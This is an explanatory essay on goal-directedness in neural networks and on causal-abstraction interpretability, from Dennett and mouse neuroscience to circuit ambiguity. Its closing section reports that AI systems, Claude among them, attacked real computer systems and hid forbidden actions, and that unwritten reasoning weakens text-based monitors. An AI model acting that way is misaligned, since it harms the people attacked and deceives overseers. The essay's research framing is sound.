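The reply invites another objection, that a system has desires only for observers who know too little physics. Dennett answers by imagining Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they may not notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it. We can choose whether to treat a system as rational,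 but how well doing so predicts its behavior is an objective fact.

Such a pattern need not correspond to any one part of the system. The designer of a chess program once complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Knowing this was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program contained no rule about bringing it out early.

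Dennett allowed that a system may also contain an internal state for each belief we attribute to it. He thought some version of this was probably true of human brains, because a brain has to produce endlessly varied behaviour with limited machinery. But this is a separate empirical claim, and it could be false of a system whose behaviour we predict perfectly.

### Arriving at an end through dynamics

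A system's own dynamics can also lead it to the same end without a represented goal. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes a classic account of this kind by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. For Nagel, a system is goal-directed if it can reach an end from many starting points and by different paths, and if internal adjustments keep it on course when something disturbs it. His example is how the body keeps the water content of blood at about 90%.

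A single line of arithmetic can produce both properties. Suppose a program moves a marker along a line, and its next position x′ depends only on its present position x:

x′ = 0.5x + 2

From 0, the marker goes to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. From 10, it goes to 7, 5.5 and 4.75. If we push it to 9, it returns through 6.5 and 5.25. It always approaches 4, although neither number in the rule x′ = 0.5x + 2 is 4 and no part of the program compares the marker's position with 4. Rewriting the rule as x′ − 4 = 0.5(x − 4) shows that every step halves the distance to 4. Changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the original rule would move the end point to 5.

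A recurrent network can behave this way in thousands of dimensions. Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as temporary attractors, states that a system's cycle of sensing and moving converges towards for a while. They also require the system to start the action in relation to the goal, compensate for disturbances, and end the action by registering success or giving up. Our one-line rule fails this last condition because nothing in it registers arrival.

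A marble in a bowl also ends up at the bottom from any starting point. Nagel didn't want to call the marble goal-directed, so he added a condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure, to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law. Convergence is therefore too broad to define having a goal, but it can be a complete explanation of why a system keeps reaching the same place.

### Yellow cheese and neurons that track progress

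Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we shouldn't expect to find goals by probing a network's internal states. Different systems may pursue cheese by entirely different internal means (philosophers call this multiple realizability), so there may be no internal pattern that they all share. The environment may also fix part of the goal. A mouse can learn to search for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. Similarly, an astronaut on the way to the Evening Star is on the way to Venus, even if the astronaut doesn't know that they are the same.

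They are right that we can't always tell what a state is about by looking only inside the system. Dennett makes a similar point about a simple thermostat, whose control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it differently. But the mouse turns left because some internal state responds to yellow on the left. The surroundings affect whether we should describe that state as being about cheese, but they don't affect whether it causes the turn.

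Rajcic and Søgaard take their biological example from *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues, 2024). Mice in a 3×3 maze had to collect water at four locations in a fixed, repeating order. Each new task changed the locations but kept the four-step loop. In a new task, experienced mice often went straight from the fourth location back to the first without having made that trip before. In recordings from seven mice, 74% of neurons in the medial frontal cortex tracked how far the mouse had got towards its next reward, wherever that reward was and however long the route. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the mice represent their progress through the task and don't need to represent a goal explicitly.

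However, a neuron that fires in the same way on the way to every reward can't determine which way the mouse turns. El-Gaby and colleagues found that some of the progress neurons also carry more specific information. Each fires at a fixed stage of the loop after a particular step, such as getting water at location 6. One such neuron fired about three rewards after the mouse got water there, when it had one stage left before returning.

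Together, these neurons encode the whole sequence of upcoming steps. When one of them was more active at its usual moment, the mouse was more likely to return to the corresponding place, up to tens of seconds later. This held after accounting for the mouse's choices on the previous ten trials. These correlations don't prove that the neurons guide the mouse, but they make the study a poor example of animals reaching goals without representing where they are going.

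### How much better than chance does a goal predict?

If we attribute goals because they predict behaviour, we can measure how well they predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical measure. In its simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares and can see which one contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be in either square.

The hypothesis is that the mouse is trying to get the cheese, which has a utility U of 1, while missing it has a utility of −1. A goal alone doesn't predict how reliably the mouse will pursue it. For each possible success rate, the researchers therefore take the policy that achieves it but is otherwise as random as possible:

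p_β(a) = e^{βU(a)} / Σ_b e^{βU(b)}

The number β sets how strongly the mouse favours the better action, and at β = 0 it chooses at random. The measure uses the β that best predicts the mouse's actual choices and compares the result with guessing among the k available actions:

G = max_β E[log₂ p_β(a) − log₂(1/k)]

Suppose the mouse chooses the cheese side 90% of the time. The best β is 1.10, which gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then

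0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47

Guessing gives log₂ 0.5 = −1, so the goal hypothesis predicts each choice better by 0.53 bits. A mouse that always chose the cheese would score 1 bit, one that chose it 80% of the time would score 0.28, and one that ignored it would score 0. Over ten choices, a score of 0.53 bits per choice adds up to 5.3 bits of evidence, which typically favours the goal hypothesis over random choice by a factor of about 40.

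The calculation requires no access to the mouse's brain or a network's activations, and it gives a score of zero for any outcome the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the score measures how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They imagine a mouse in a grid where every move leads into a black hole. Any behaviour is optimal for reaching the black hole, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it is trying to get there. Dennett could accept this, since attributing a goal doesn't explain behaviour if it doesn't help predict anything.

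### When the goal that predicts best is the wrong one

Another experiment by MacDermott and colleagues poses a harder problem for this view. They calculated optimal policies for a windy 4×10 grid with a cliff along the top edge, where the goal was to reach any square in a region at the top right. Enlarging this region from one square to several made the task easier, and the true reward then predicted the policy less well. The best-fitting utility function, however, still predicted it well. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares fitted better than the true reward. Someone who attributed goals by predictive success would therefore have chosen a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for.

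Behaviour also doesn't always show which of two outcomes is the end and which is the means. Suppose the cheese is always behind a red door, and the mouse can affect whether it gets the cheese only by choosing which door to open. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse then scores at least as high for opening the red door as for getting the cheese.

More experiments, such as moving the cheese to another door, would narrow the possibilities. In principle, an observer who can design new environments can identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone. But Arghal and colleagues point out that this result also requires the agent to see everything relevant, always act optimally and generalise perfectly. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions, so they turned to probes.

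Without such experiments, we can infer little from a good score about how a network will behave in new conditions. For example, one network might follow the cheese and another a lamp, both with 90% reliability. If the lamp always hangs over the cheese, both networks score 0.53 bits for seeking cheese. If we then place the lamp at random, the lamp-follower finds the cheese only half the time and its score drops to zero. To predict this before moving the lamp, we need to know what each network responds to. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can change with the conditions, and suggest that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm could identify its goals more robustly.

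This is a good argument for looking inside the network, but it doesn't show that we will find a represented goal there. In the rule x′ = 0.5x + 2, the two numbers cause the marker to move as it does. We can use them to predict exactly where it will go after any new push, even though no state stands for the destination.

### A goal supplied on request

The case for a represented goal is much stronger when a network can take on a new goal without further training. Suppose we run the grid network twice on the same layout with the same weights. In the first run we tell it to fetch the key, and in the second, a coin in the opposite direction. The network's first move differs between the runs. If all the activations available to later layers were the same in both runs at some point, the move would be the same too. Some difference between the two instructions must therefore persist from input to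 output.

If there are eight possible objects and each requires a different route, the network has to distinguish at least eight cases, which takes at least 3 bits. A transformer can leave this information spread across the instruction's tokens and attend to them when it chooses each move. Wherever the information is, it counts as a representation under the definition used here. The transformer that traces paths through trees has such a representation, since it copies the goal node to the position where it outputs the path.

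Any behavioural measure of such an agent must also include the instruction. Suppose cheese and olives lie on opposite sides, and an agent is told at random which one to fetch and obeys 90% of the time. It gets cheese in half of the trials, so its score for seeking cheese is zero. Its score for fetching what it was told to fetch is 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point in general terms.

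The argument doesn't show that the persisting state represents the marker standing on the key's square, or ranks that outcome above others. The state might encode only the word "key" and trigger a stored route. The argument also doesn't apply to a network with a single fixed goal, such as the Sokoban network, because training can build that goal into the weights.

### What 1,000 classifiers can tell us

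To support their claim that networks don't directly encode goals, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two groups of points, but the groups came from different random distributions in each task. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the probes may have been unsuitable, but they take the failure of both kinds as a sign that a goal can take too many forms to be recognisable.

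However, a classifier's weights determine everything it does. If the two tasks require different boundaries between the groups, we can tell the networks apart by running a few test points through them. If the boundaries are practically the same, the networks do the same thing, and a probe has no difference to find. In either case, a probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing from the weights.

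A probe on a network's weights can miss what the network computes. Take a linear network with two successive weights, y = w₂w₁x. The pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both compute 6x, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both compute −6x. No linear probe on the two weights can separate these functions, but multiplying the weights does. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply two numbers, but larger networks add other difficulties. For example, ten hidden units can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the function, and a set of 1,000 networks contains very few of these arrangements.

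Most of the probes in earlier sections didn't face this problem, because researchers trained each one on activations from a single network, where a given position in the activation vector means the same thing across inputs. The experiment is evidence that a probe for one network may not work on another, or that pooling raw weights won't produce a universal goal detector. It doesn't test whether a particular network's activations carry its goal.

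We can learn even less about agents from this result, because a classifier that assigns points to groups doesn't choose means to an end. Even if the probes had succeeded, they would have recovered only which task each network was trained on, and we wouldn't need to call that task the network's goal.

### The theorem about world models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a representation of the world, because "the world is its own best model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show a limit to this idea in *General agents contain world models*, where they prove that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an observer can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices.

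The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities P that an action in one state leads to another. The agent receives a goal together with the current state and what has happened so far. A goal consists of up to n subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent may be imperfect, but its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its policy alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

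|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a step up on the grid works 80% of the time (P = 0.8) and δ = 0.2. For an agent that can handle only two subgoals in a row, the estimate of P could be off by as much as 0.63, which makes it useless. The maximum error falls to 0.063 with 101 subgoals and 0.032 with 401. An agent that can handle long sequences must therefore have learned the probabilities accurately, even if it often fails.

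The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, the agent might choose between making at least k of 100 attempted steps succeed and making fewer than k succeed, with a different opening move for each option. A competent agent will choose the first option when k is small and the second when k is large. If a step works about 80% of the time, the agent should switch near k = 80, so we can estimate that rate from where it switches.

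Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although the agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, the average error of the recovered model shrank as they learned to handle longer goals. The researchers also prove that no such recovery is possible for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because an optimal agent of this kind can behave the same whatever the probabilities are. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

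The theorem is about the agent's model of the world, not its goal. The observer supplies a goal as input every time and watches what the agent does with it, so the method can't show whether the agent has a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues contrast the method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal instead of the environment.

The theorem shows that the policy "contains" a model in the sense that it encodes the model's information. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. The information might be spread over the agent's responses to many goals without forming a state that later computation uses. Researchers would still need probes and interventions to find such a state. The theorem does make it harder to counter the argument about requested goals by appealing to stored routes. With eight objects, there are already 512 possible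 sequences of three, so a network that handles all of them is unlikely to have a separate response for each.

### Why this move, and why always the key?

When the marker goes up, we can ask why it made that move at that moment, and why its moves keep bringing it to the key across layouts. An explanation can answer one of these questions well and the other badly.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett explains when citing a goal helps to explain a pattern of behavior. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These actions may share no physiological feature that its other actions lack, but they all tend to get it food. A thermostat, however, closes its switch by the same simple mechanism every time, so we gain little by adding that it wants the room to be warm.

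Behaviour that keeps converging on an outcome need not depend on a represented goal. For example, the Sokoban network usually takes shorter routes, and it could do so without representing that as a goal. Training, the structure of the weights or the network's dynamics can explain the convergence instead. Such an explanation must also specify the conditions in which the convergence holds. Otherwise it can fail when conditions change, as does the explanation that the lamp-follower is seeking cheese.

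To explain a single move, we need the causes at work during that forward pass. If we had told the network to fetch the key, one of those causes would be the state that carries this instruction, and without it we couldn't explain why the marker didn't go down to the coin instead. If the network has only ever had one target, the weights and the positions of the walls and the key may explain the move completely. In that case, we need experiments to find out whether a represented goal belongs in the explanation.

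The answers to the two questions can even involve different outcomes. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water every day. Experiments with artificial light indicate that they are keeping the brightness around them roughly constant, but the behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit that goes with darkness, such as safety from predators. A sinking plankton is responding to light and needn't represent a predator. Similarly, the maze mouse learned to head for the top-right corner because it was rewarded for reaching cheese, but on any particular step the cheese may have no influence on where it goes.

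## Can different mechanisms explain the same action equally well?

Two explanations can cite different causes for the same action and still predict the result of every experiment that researchers run. To compare them, we need a standard for when an algorithm explains a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) develop the most widely used standard in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because its weights and activations account for everything it does. We still lack a simpler algorithm that is faithful to those facts and that people can understand.

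An algorithm here is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. To claim that it explains a network, a researcher assigns a group of activations to each variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing its assigned activations.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher uses activation patching to replace the activations assigned to a variable in the algorithm with those from a second input, gives the variable the value it has on that input, and checks whether the network and the algorithm produce the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains that for large networks, researchers look for an approximate match, measured by the proportion of swaps on which the two agree.

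### Two algorithms for one lamp

Suppose three switches, a, b and c, control a lamp that is on when an odd number of them are on. Let 1 mean on and 0 mean off. Two different algorithms set the lamp correctly for every combination of switches. The first computes p, which is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1 and 0 otherwise, then turns the lamp on if exactly one of p and c is 1. The second computes q from b and c in the same way, then combines q with a.

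Now take a network whose first layer copies the switches, so that h₁ = a, h₂ = b and h₃ = c. Later layers add these up to get s and compute

y = r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2)

where r replaces negative numbers with zero. For s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the output y is 0, 1, 0 and 1, as it should be.

To test the first algorithm, we assign h₁ and h₂ to p. Let the original input be (1, 0, 0) and the second input (0, 1, 0). Since p is 1 on both, the lamp should stay on when we copy h₁ and h₂ from the second run into the original. Copying them gives (0, 1, 0), and y is 1, as predicted. To test the second algorithm, we assign h₂ and h₃ to q, which is 0 on the original input and 1 on the second. Since a is still 1, the lamp should go off when we copy h₂ and h₃. Copying them gives (1, 1, 0), and y is 0, as predicted.

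Each algorithm passes all 64 possible swaps of this kind, because the output depends only on whether the total is odd. But the network adds up all three switches and computes neither p nor q. The comparison of a with b exists only in our mapping from h₁ and h₂ to p.

In a different experiment, we remove the term 2r(s − 2), and the lamp fails only when all three switches are on. The first algorithm can't explain this failure, because p and c have the same values on (1, 1, 1) as on (0, 0, 1), where the lamp still works. The second algorithm can't explain it either, for the same reason. If we instead explain the network as counting switches, we predict the failure correctly.

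### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ambiguities in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what was left, and found 85 that made no errors. They then found an average of about 536 consistent ways per circuit to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR.

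They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched their variables. They found 159 mappings that passed every interchange test, including at least one for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce them significantly further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

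These counts exaggerate how many different ideas there are about what a network does. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, and they seem to count a working circuit again when it has a harmless extra connection. But some of the problem would remain with stricter counting, because both algorithms they tried on the XOR network fitted it perfectly.

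Researchers can't enumerate every circuit in a language model, but they can look for alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 20 in common, would score 20/180, or 0.11. If both nearly reproduce the model's performance, a score this low means the task has two very different circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their activations with values from other inputs.

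Some of this ambiguity arises because the network has redundant circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that several parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time when the model reasons in text. Two circuits may then each be enough to produce the answer because the network uses both. An explanation that describes only one of them is incomplete, but the other circuit doesn't contradict it.

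### When almost any algorithm fits

In the lamp example, we assigned activations to variables without transforming them first. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may first transform a layer's activations with any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, mainly that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some state that produces it. In effect, a flexible enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations to values that make the network give that answer.

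Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did, and "false" if only one matched. With linear mappings, algorithms that compare the vectors in pairs fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network made the comparisons. With non-linear mappings, this difference disappeared. The most complex mappings reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every mapping, probably because the mappings weren't powerful enough.

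They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another, where the model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The two smallest models never learned to do this, but the algorithm could still be fitted to them. It also fitted models of every size perfectly when their weights were random. An untrained model can't be carrying out the algorithm, so the mapping itself must have learned the task.

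### Narrowing the choice

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's own performance fairly closely during training, which suggests that they mostly detect what the model has learned. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too can learn part of the task. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers had found causal variables with non-linear representations in small recurrent networks but not in any pretrained large language model. Linear mappings are therefore a reasonable default for language models, but not a complete solution, because the lamp example used no transformation at all and still allowed two algorithms. A rule that each variable must correspond to a single activation would have excluded both algorithms.

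Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear mapping did poorly, which indicates that it had memorised names. This test catches overfitted mappings, but the two lamp algorithms would pass it because they hold for every input. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation couldn't narrow the options to one in their networks either.

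We could also accept several explanations if each serves its purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Either algorithm will do for someone who only wants to control the lamp by swapping pairs of activations, but someone who wants to know what happens when part of the network fails needs the one that counts switches.

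All these replies depend on assumptions, and Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state them. They ask anyone making a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the strategy's assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were false. For the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between names, one assumption is that the circuit contains every pathway that matters. A large patching effect doesn't test this. Explanations based on sparse features also assume that the features are the network's own parts. Lin and Liu cite a study in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

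None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions, and eight at least partly treated a good test score as if it established the cause. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them. They also report finding no such section in 30 more papers, but the people who classified those read only the abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed one in the main text. The counts are weak evidence about the field, though the argument for stating assumptions doesn't depend on them. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate.

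### A plan or a bundle of rules?

Suppose one researcher says the marker on our grid follows a plan, and another says it follows a set of learned rules. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places. The two researchers' explanations may or may not be incompatible under this definition.

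The two explanations predict different moves if the rules don't use later moves, as with the three local rules that fitted the original grid. If we edit the activations that supposedly represent the turn at the top of column 2 so that they represent a blocked passage, a marker with a plan should look for another route, while one that follows the local rules should still go up.

The Sokoban network can be described by its plan or by its plan extension kernels. The two descriptions are compatible because each kernel is a rule for lengthening a route by one square. Both would lead to the same prediction about the effect of editing a path channel, so the plan is a causal abstraction of the rules. Any planning program consists of simple rules, so the network can consist of them and still plan.

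The chess network is harder to classify, because learned patterns could also make the knight sacrifice depend on the later rook move. If the network has learned a separate pattern for each tactic, damaging one pattern should leave the others intact, and the network should often fail on new combinations of familiar moves. If it builds sequences of moves from reusable parts, damaging the part that handles rook moves should affect many tactics, and the network should rarely fail on new combinations.

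A network may also plan on some inputs and use rules on others, or add the influences of both together. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly combined a two-step path with a direct shortcut to get from Dallas to Austin. In such cases, measuring how much each mechanism contributes is more useful than asking which explanation is correct.

### One prompt or every input?

Even when no other explanation fits equally well, an explanation may apply to very few inputs. Ameisen and colleagues designed attribution graphs to describe a model's computation on chosen prompts, whereas the kernels in the Sokoban network apply to every board. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found a separate circuit for each variant of a task, such as sentences with different syntax, and tested each circuit on the other variants. Only 43 of 136 pairs of circuits (32%) worked on each other's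 variants. In some pairs neither circuit worked on the other's variant, which is good evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for what people consider one task.

The size of a circuit's components also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across a task, but removing them damaged other tasks as much as their own. Removing circuits made of single neurons mainly damaged their own task, but few of the same neurons recurred across that task. Deleting a circuit to remove one kind of action therefore risks either damaging other abilities or missing many cases.

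Much of what large models do also remains unexplained. Attribution graphs gave no satisfying insight for about three quarters of the prompts in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, and even the useful graphs left out part of the computation.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had moved away from this aim over the previous year. It now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

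One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only text may therefore miss more. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted and what in its situation led it to act.

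Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

These reasons are mostly practical, and they don't show that a complete explanation is impossible. Explaining one action on one input may be enough to investigate a single incident. Predicting what a model will do in a new situation requires an explanation that covers more inputs, and the low rate of transfer between variants of a task suggests that such an explanation is hard to find. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

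*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how neurons together select an action. But if single neurons are the natural parts of a network, researchers would have a principled reason to map variables onto neurons directly, which would rule out many of the rival explanations that flexible mappings allow.
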